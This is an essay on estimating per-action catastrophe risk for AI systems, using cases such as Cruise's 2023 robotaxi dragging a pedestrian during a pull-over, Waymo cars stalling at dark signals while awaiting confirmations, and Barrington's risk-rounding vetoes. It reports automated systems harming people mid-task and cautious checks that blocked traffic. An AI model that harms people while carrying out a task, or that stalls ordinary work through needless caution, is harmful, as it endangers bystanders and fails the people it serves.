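# Estimating how often an AI system's actions cause catastrophe, and why the estimates are hard to get

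## What a per-action catastrophe rate is, and why doing nothing is not always safe

Some schemes for keeping AI systems safe let a system take an action only if the chance of that action leading to a catastrophe is below a fixed limit. Such a scheme could govern a chatbot, a car, a drone or a program that runs a power grid. In each case, somebody has to estimate the chance, which is extremely small for the worst outcomes.

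A catastrophe here is an outcome so bad that designers want to keep its rate below some stated and very small limit. For vehicles it usually means a death or a serious injury, but a general definition is harder. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points. The first is the value that results if nobody deploys the AI system. Anything below this baseline is harmful, but that includes a robot knocking over a vase, so the paper adds a second and typically far lower point, which is roughly the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what humans want. A system is more catastrophic the further it moves the outcome from the first point towards the second. Counting deaths is enough for a car, but the baseline is still useful to remember because never putting a car on the road is very different from having a moving car do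 nothing.

The catastrophe rate is the expected number of catastrophes per unit of exposure, such as an hour or a mile. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, put the rate for human drivers at $10^{-6}$ deaths per hour of driving and proposed a target of $10^{-9}$ for machines. They based the target on the fatality rate of air bags and on aviation standards. Their figure for a wing spontaneously coming off an aircraft is also $10^{-9}$. The target is a guess about what the public will tolerate, and a reasonable person could pick a different one.

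Per-action risk belongs to a single decision. It is the probability that a catastrophe follows if the system takes a given action in a given situation and then carries on with its usual policy, meaning the rule or trained model that picks its actions. In symbols, for a situation $s$, an action $a$ and a policy $\pi$:

$$R^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr(\text{catastrophe at some later time} \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi)$$

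The minimum of this quantity over all policies is the risk that remains if the system acts as well as possible afterwards.

An action's risk depends heavily on the policy that follows it. Suppose a car is doing 20 metres a second (72 km/h) with a pedestrian standing in the road 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The action is to hold speed for one more tenth of a second, which uses up 2 metres. If the car then brakes fully, it stops with 3 metres to spare. If it waits another three tenths of a second before braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. The same action therefore has a risk close to zero under the first policy and close to one under the second. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a situation irrecoverable when nothing bad has happened yet but no sequence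 of actions can prevent a bad outcome. Their example is also a car that is too close to a pedestrian, and moving too fast, to avoid a collision.

So the risk of an action depends partly on the rest of the software. If an engineer improves the braking, the risk changes for every action that might come before braking, and data the company collected earlier measure the risk under the old policy. Adding a component that blocks risky actions also changes the risk, because the component affects what the system does after each action.

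### From an hour to a tenth of a second

A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. Dividing the hourly rates by 36,000 gives the averages:

| Catastrophe rate per hour | Average per decision |
|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ (human drivers) | $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ (Mobileye's target) | $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ |

This division assigns each crash to exactly one decision, whereas per-action risk, as defined above, can count the same crash against many decisions. On an hour's drive with a total risk of $10^{-6}$, the first decision has a per-action risk of about $10^{-6}$ because the whole drive comes after it. The chance of having stayed safe can only fall as time passes, a point that *EigenSafe* (2025) makes about robots in general, so a long enough horizon makes every action look dangerous. Designers can limit the horizon to, say, ten seconds after the action.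 Each crash still counts against the roughly one hundred decisions made in the ten seconds before it, so the average per-action risk is $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$ instead of $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$. A risk limit without a stated horizon is therefore ambiguous by a factor of a hundred or more.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular decision, because risk clusters. On an empty motorway, almost nothing the car does in a given tenth of a second matters much. As an extreme case, suppose that one decision in every million, or about one every 28 hours of driving, carried all the danger at the human rate. Each of those decisions would carry a risk of $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$. A limit set at the average would block all of these risky decisions. A limit loose enough to allow them would be nearly worthless as a guarantee, because if each of the 36,000 decisions in an hour carried the maximum allowed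 risk, the expected toll would be about one death an hour.

Power grids are a real example of this clustering. The control agent in *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) takes remedial actions only when the load on the busiest line reaches a critical threshold. Averaging that agent's risk over all time steps would mostly measure the hours when the load was below the threshold and the agent took no remedial action.

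### Forbidding actions above a limit

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a philosophical version of the risk limit. Barrington wants AI systems to obey absolute prohibitions, such as one on killing, that no amount of good can outweigh. Such prohibitions have a familiar problem with risk. A ban on every action that *might* kill would stop the system from driving to the supermarket, while a ban on only those actions *certain* to kill would let it take appalling risks.

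Barrington's answer is to compute the expected weight of the duties an act would violate and round it to the nearest multiple of some unit. If one killing has weight 1 and the unit is $u$, an act with a probability $p$ of killing one person rounds to zero as long as $p$ is below $u/2$. The system may then weigh the act's ordinary advantages and disadvantages, so it can allow the trip to the supermarket. Rounding the expected weight rather than the probability makes the limit stricter for larger disasters. For an act that would kill a thousand people, the permitted probability is a thousand times smaller. Barrington leaves the size of the unit to context, which is reasonable for a proof of concept, but choosing that size is most of the problem for an engineer.

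Barrington suggests two ways to train such a system. One is to punish it for the risk it took whatever the outcome, so that a system which prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient is punished even when the headache goes away. The other is to build two modules: a maximiser that proposes actions, and a vetoer that carries them out unless the risk is unacceptable. The maximiser can affect the world only through the vetoer. Both methods require someone or something to know the probability already. Barrington concedes in a footnote that training ordinarily conveys risk through how often outcomes occur, so the system has to learn the probabilities before anyone can train it to recognise risk. A handful of patients is enough to learn the painkiller's 50% risk, but learning a risk of one death in a million hours is the hard part of the scheme.

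Another of Barrington's examples shows how much the risk of an action depends on the agent's information. Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is up, pulling the trigger kills her but holding fire lets many other people die. If an empty chamber is up, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Barrington stipulates that a 1% risk of killing is acceptable, so Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if Ronnie knew which chamber was up, he should not pull it in either case. Barrington uses the case to show that his agents break an axiom of standard decision theory (he thinks they are right to). The case also shows that the risk can change from 0.01 to 0 or 1 when Ronnie learns which chamber is up, even though the gun is the same. Similarly, a better camera can change a car's per-action risk for the same manoeuvre on the same road.

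Another problem is that a risky act can be split into smaller ones. Barrington imagines an act that is certain to kill someone, divided into $n$ smaller acts that each have a probability of $1/n$ of killing. If $n is large enough, the risk of each smaller act rounds to zero, so the system may do all of them. This is an odd corner case in philosophy, but it is ordinary operation for a car that makes ten decisions a second. Even a limit of one in a million per decision would allow a total risk of up to 3.6% an hour, which is 36,000 times the human rate.

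The arithmetic behind that figure is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. If $C_i$ is the event that action $i$ leads to a catastrophe, then

$$\Pr(C_1 \text{ or } C_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } C_N) \le \Pr(C_1) + \Pr(C_2) + \dots + \Pr(C_N).$$

The total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, however the events depend on one another. Engineers also use this bound to divide up a risk limit. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) fixes a total and divides it among the individual constraints. The shares need not be equal, but they must add up to no more than the total. A car could use almost none of its allowance on the empty motorway and keep the rest for a junction, provided that it can distinguish the two.

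How much the bound overstates the risk depends on how often the events overlap. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) finds it nearly exact for a planned path, with a true failure probability of about 0.99% when the total allowance is 1%. That calculation assumes that a collision at one time step does not usually imply a collision at another. Very fine steps make this assumption less accurate, since two positions a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) shows that the bound overstates the risk more as the steps get denser. If ten successive decisions all lead into the same possible crash, with a probability of $10^{-6}$, the sum counts it ten times and comes to $10^{-5}$. The error is on the cautious side, but it can lead the system to reject good routes.

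Barrington's own remedy for splitting is to count the risk the system has already run, for example by rounding more finely after the first small act than before it. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a running account of this kind for language-model agents that call software tools. They multiply each action's probability of failure by the severity of the consequences. The sum of these products over a task is its expected harm, whether or not the failures are independent. Their ledger keeps a running total for actions the agent carries out directly. If the next action would push the total over a budget, the agent must use a safer mode, such as asking a human for approval.

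In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, the ledger raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful failure from 7.02% to 11.82%, using the same amount of computing. The budget ran out partway through, and the agent then used its checks on late actions that carried little risk. Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective each check was rather than measuring it, so this is weak evidence against budgets in general. Their mathematical result is probably more important for anyone who wants a guarantee. The ledger caps the expected harm of the directly executed actions, but only if every entry is at least as large as the true expected harm at that step. Estimates that are right only on average will sometimes be too low, and then the cap fails.

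### When there is no harmless way to stop

A veto on risky actions is practical if the system can always do nothing instead. In its document on how its chatbot Claude should behave, Anthropic lists a few hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and notes that refusing is always compatible with all of them. A developer can therefore set very low limits on risk. Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and says that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Refusing leaves people with good reasons for asking without help, and Anthropic considers overcaution a serious problem, but refusing does not itself cause the catastrophe that the constraint is meant to prevent.

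Doing nothing is not always safe for a car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They give the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side. No action, including doing nothing, can ensure that none of the other cars will hit it. Designers can't forbid this situation, because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid it would be "staying in the parking lot".

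Researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to limit an AI system's side effects by comparing its behaviour with what would have happened had it done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction works as a standard for a cleaning robot but would be disastrous for a car on a highway. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the trip does not solve the problem if the system took over from a human driver at speed. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives a simple example, in which a car about to enter a curve goes off the road if the system does nothing.

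Switching off a drone is harmless only when it is on the ground. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones on test flights at Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their own propellers within four minutes of each other, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had indicated that the drones had landed, and a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. The accident record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives an improper altitude indication after the update as the probable cause, and lists no injuries. Cutting the power is the right action for a drone that has landed, so the risk depended on whether the drones had landed, which the software got wrong.

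In a power grid, doing nothing can let one failure cause others. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), which describes a simulated grid for training control programs, works through a case in which one line carries too much current and the controller does nothing. The line goes out of service, its load shifts and overloads three more lines, those go out too, and the whole grid goes down. Splitting a node at one substation prevents the initial overload. Inaction can also be dangerous in medical devices. A program that doses insulin cannot ensure safety by withholding the dose, because a spike in the patient's blood glucose is one of the violations that Thomas and colleagues list.

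For systems like these, a fixed limit may rule out every available action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recommends that the system then take the least risky one. Under Barrington's rounding, however, two forbidden actions with nearly equal risks will almost always round to the same value, so the system may choose between them on other grounds. Either way, the system has to compare risks, and overestimating one can itself be dangerous. A chatbot that overestimates the danger of answering withholds an answer, but a car that overestimates the danger of carrying on may brake hard in front of a lorry. The car's estimates for carrying on, braking and swerving must all be good enough to rank the three correctly, and it has about a tenth of a second to produce them.

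### Where an estimate can come from

The most direct method is to count the catastrophes in operating records over a known number of miles or hours. Near misses, events that came close to a crash by some measure, are far more common, but turning them into a catastrophe rate requires a separate estimate of how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Simulation can stage any number of dangerous situations without hurting anybody, but its results are only as accurate as the simulator. Labellers, usually people, can mark recorded situations or actions as catastrophic or not, and a model can learn from these labels to judge new ones. A formal model can be used to prove that certain crashes cannot happen as long as stated assumptions hold, such as an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake.

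Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who favour formal models, are sceptical of most other methods. They argue that a company can accumulate miles on empty roads, and that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably breaks down in the rare, difficult cases. They object to simulation because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be inaccurate for another. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly, and engineers then install a new policy that, with a probability of $10^{-8}$, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulated drivers may not react to the odd manoeuvre, because the old policy never performed it. The new policy would then look safe in simulation even though its true risk was ten times the $10^{-9}$ target.

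## The Cruise crash of 2023, in which the fallback manoeuvre did the harm

A fallback manoeuvre is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, such as braking, pulling over or landing. Like any other action, it has its own per-action risk, so it isn't automatically a safe option when every other estimate fails. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) during a fallback manoeuvre to get out of the traffic.

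The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. Two documents describe the crash in detail. Cruise filed the first, its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The second is a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published it with a law firm's investigation of how the company had dealt with regulators.

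### The crash at 5th and Market

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi. Exponent reconstructed the timing from video and the car's own data:

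| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
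| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, later reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | rising from 0 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too. People take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes just over another second, so even a driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had too little time. Exponent lists a weakness in the software as a contributing factor. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it planned the robotaxi's path without accounting for the possibility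 that the collision would throw her into the robotaxi's lane.

The car's drive forward after the impact was avoidable. In Exponent's view, an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second before pulling forward, and its traction control then registered the resistance of the woman's body. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. It finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

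The Nissan and the first impact had already injured her, and Cruise said in the recall filing only that a wrongly chosen pull-over could increase the risk of injury.

### Staying put or pulling over

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. According to Cruise, the choice depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over. Pulling over is a sensible default, since a car standing in a live lane blocks traffic and may be hit from behind. But if somebody is under the car, moving it is far worse than leaving it there.

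The software got the location of the impact wrong. It inferred which part of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying too low for the relevant lidar sensors to detect, except for one raised leg bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. Cruise's scheme required a stop in the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have required an emergency stop.

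According to Exponent, the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. Cruise's software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It had therefore already made the cautious assumption that it had hit a person, but it made no similarly cautious assumption about where that person was.

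A simple calculation shows how sure the car needed to be. Let $q$ be the probability that somebody is lying in front of the car or under it, and assume that driving on would then certainly cause a serious injury. Let $r_{\text{stay}}$ be the risk of staying put, and $r_{\text{pull}}$ the risk of pulling over when nobody is there. Pulling over is safer only if

$$q + (1-q)\,r_{\text{pull}} < r_{\text{stay}}.$$

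Suppose that staying put has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a serious injury and that pulling over on a clear road has a 1 in 100,000 chance. For pulling over to be safer, $q$ has to be below about 1 in 11,000. These numbers are invented, but $q$ always has to be smaller than the risk of staying put, which is usually small for a car stopped on a city street with its hazard lights on. $q$ can hardly be that low when the car has just hit what was probably a person and lost track of her.

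A limit on per-action risk would not have helped if it had relied on the same tracking data. That data placed the woman at the side of the car, so the estimated risk of pulling over would have been low.

An error in Cruise's map also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it did not need to move even for the manoeuvre it had chosen. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot.

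Waiting a few seconds might have brought in better information. Cruise had remote staff who received the first report of any accident. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over. The law firm could not interview either of them. One reason to wait when the facts are unclear is that a stopped car can still pull over later, but it can't undo dragging somebody.

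### Once in 10 million to 100 million miles

Cruise then tried to estimate how often this could happen again. It reviewed its historical driving data and ran extensive simulations of comparable situations. The work took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. On 26 October it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur "every 10 million - 100 million miles of driving on average". It paused its driverless fleet the same day, two days after California suspended its permits.

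The recall covered 950 units of the software. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, one such collision would happen about every three and a half months at the high end of Cruise's range, or about every three years at the low end.

The range is also too wide to show whether the software meets some risk limits. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, it comes to between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions per hour. If the limit is $10^{-6}$ per hour, the low end is a fifth of the limit and the high end is twice the limit. Using the high end is more cautious, but even that may be too low, because Cruise gave no confidence level for either end.

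Counting injuries alone would have given a much wider range. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. The usual 95% confidence bounds for one event in five million miles are one per 0.9 million miles and one per 200 million miles. (Bounds computed this way contain the true rate in 95% of repeated trials.) Cruise's range is narrower because it also draws on the simulations and the wider data review, but the filing contains no calculation that would let an outsider check them.

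Cruise also gave no estimate of the risk added by its software change. With the change, the car would have stayed put on 2 October, but cars presumably stand in traffic more often.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic signals

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city blocked traffic by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of rides. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

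Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

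A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose a company can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, hardly any have to wait. If fifteen arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after twenty minutes a hundred requests are waiting and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front. Asking for help and waiting then causes a long obstruction instead of a short pause, even though the car's software hasn't changed.

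This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo describes the harm as congestion, which is much less serious than dragging a pedestrian, but a blocked street can also delay an ambulance.

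During the outage Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Crossing more decisively should cause fewer blockages, but it makes the cars depend more on their software's decisions at junctions where the signals have failed. Waymo gave no figures for either risk, or for how many of its cars got stuck.

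### Estimating the risk of a fallback

A fallback needs its own estimate because averages over all driving hide its risk. If a car pulled over after a collision once every 100,000 miles, then on Cruise's figures between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of those pull-overs would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury. Somebody standing next to the car as it starts to pull over would face an alarming risk, even though the rate per mile looks tiny.

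Driving data contain few fallback manoeuvres. In the same example, five million miles would include only 50 pull-overs. If the true risk of harm were one in 100 per pull-over, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the 50 did any harm, and if it were one in 1,000, the chance would be 95%. A clean record over five million miles could barely distinguish between the two risks. Waymo's crash record covers over 100 million miles, but almost all of them were driven while the power was on. Its 7,000 crossings at dark signals on one Saturday are a large sample, but they all come from one power cut and provide little evidence about the next.

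In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. This seems right, because an earthquake could cut the power, block roads and take down the network that carries the confirmations, and no company can drive enough miles in earthquakes to estimate the risk by counting.

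Errors in this estimate also affect the risk estimate for ordinary driving, because the fallback is part of the car's policy. If pulling over is more dangerous than the car's designers believed, any risk estimate that assumes the car can pull over safely is too low. The same applies to estimates for a system with a safety filter that hands control to the fallback when it finds no permitted action.

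### The minimal risk condition in current rules

The industry calls the state that a fallback should reach a *minimal risk condition*. Cruise used the term for a stop away from active traffic. The company ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability the car had left. A car with a serious malfunction could still pull over to the side of the road, while one that had completely lost its main driving system stopped in its lane. This scheme chose a manoeuvre by what the car could still do, rather than by comparing the risks of the possible stopping places. It is hard to tell whether Cruise had also compared those risks, because it released the engineering analysis with heavy redactions, as Stanford CIS (2024) noted.

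In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules, lists as number 185. It uses the term *mitigated* risk condition, which is more modest than "minimal" because "minimal" implies that somebody has compared the alternatives. According to proposed guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. Both options open to Cruise's car could fit that description.

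Manufacturers must report when a car needs to reach the condition and fails. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, notes that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A regulator who counted only these reports would miss some of the most useful evidence about how dangerous fallbacks are.

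The UN rules do not appear to set a numerical limit on that danger. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes them as relying more on safety management, monitoring in service and a "safety case" than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a parallel UN technical regulation, also finds no single performance threshold. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft of that regulation, partly to inform any future American rules.

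A manufacturer's safety case should probably include an estimate of fallback risk. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes a similar analysis, in which manufacturers would use the frequency and severity of a performance problem to judge whether it poses an unreasonable risk. For its pull-over, Cruise could estimate the frequency only to within a factor of ten, even after three weeks of work.

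## Waymo's record and the miles needed to estimate a fatality rate

Cruise's injury count covered a little over five million driverless miles. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. If counting crashes can produce a catastrophe rate for any self-driving car, it should do so for Waymo's. The method works well for injuries, but Waymo's record is only just long enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, and the result of that comparison depends on which deaths one counts.

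### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths happen independently of one another at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. Somebody who has seen $n$ miles without a death can reject any rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

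This is a 95% confidence bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After a hundred million miles without a death, the bound is three deaths per hundred million miles, which is still about two and a half times the rate for American drivers.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

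Measuring the rate precisely takes far longer. If a fleet has had $k$ deaths, chance alone moves the count by about $\sqrt{k}$, so the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, and a fleet with the human fatality rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before reaching that number. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the hundred test cars, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating at 95% confidence that it is safer. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate.

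Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye approached the problem from the other side and calculated how often an unsafe car would pass the test. Their lemma concerns an event with probability $p$ per trial, where $p$ is below 0.1. In $1/p$ independent trials, the chance that the event never happens is

$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

The proof needs only the inequality $1-x \ge e^{-2x}$, which holds for small $x$. The bound is loose, because the chance is close to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, when $p$ is tiny. So a car that kills someone once in a million hours on average has a more than one-in-three chance of going a million hours without killing anyone, and that record would not distinguish it from a car that never kills.

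At an average of 30 mph, a million hours of driving covers 30 million miles, and the billion hours behind Mobileye's target of $10^{-9}$ deaths an hour cover 30 billion miles. Those distances correspond to $1/p$, and 95% confidence requires about three times as many miles, or 90 billion for Mobileye's target. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 430 years to drive 90 billion miles.

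Mobileye's figure of 30 million miles for matching human drivers is consistent with RAND's 275 million, which is about nine times larger. A factor of three comes from the 95% confidence that RAND required. The other factor of three comes from Mobileye's rounder figure for the human fatality rate, $10^{-6}$ deaths an hour. At 30 mph, that is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the rate RAND used.

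### Injuries in 271 million miles

Injuries happen often enough for Waymo's mileage to support a comparison with human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules, and human drivers' crashes from state police records for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways from the human data. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by how much its own cars drive there. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

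Waymo publishes the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human rate, which makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
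| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. If "catastrophe" includes serious injuries, the first row gives a usable catastrophe rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.2.

The intervals account only for chance, though, and the two sets of records also differ in how crashes are reported. Waymo has to report far more minor crashes than people do, and human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for the unreported human crashes in the last row of the table. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be nearer 700 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, where the missing human crashes probably make it look slightly worse than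 it is. On the other hand, Waymo leaves a crash out of the first row if it can't obtain the police report in time, and with only three crashes in that row, one or two missing reports would noticeably change the result.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did. That seems a good answer for injuries in general, but it is less convincing for deaths, where a few empty seats could change the count from three to two.

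The comparison is also with the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet. Waymo says it cannot compute a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that all self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from somebody who then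 left the scene.

Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the crashes that passed this test, over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had in the same places, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% by the usual calculation for a count of 64. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to the figure Waymo itself reports.

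The agreement on injuries is reassuring because IIHS did not rely on how Waymo sorted the crashes. It did rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other self-driving companies don't disclose theirs, so nobody could compute a rate for them. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn that reading every crash report by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow. The study period also included no driverless freeway trips, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

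### Counting the deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At least two people have died in crashes that involved its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another of the vehicles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider, who died. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or a death, which suggests that few other fatal crashes had happened by June 2026.

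The rule of three extends to records with deaths in them. The bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. For one death that gives $4.74/n$ instead of $3/n$, and for two it gives $6.30/n$. Over 271.3 million miles, the results per 100 million miles are:

| Deaths counted | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
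| 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |

Early estimates put American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. The upper bound on Waymo's fatality rate would be just below that if there had been no deaths, but it is well above with one or two. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over the same distance, and a fleet with the same fatality rate would have two or fewer 37% of the time. A count of two deaths is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers or no safer.

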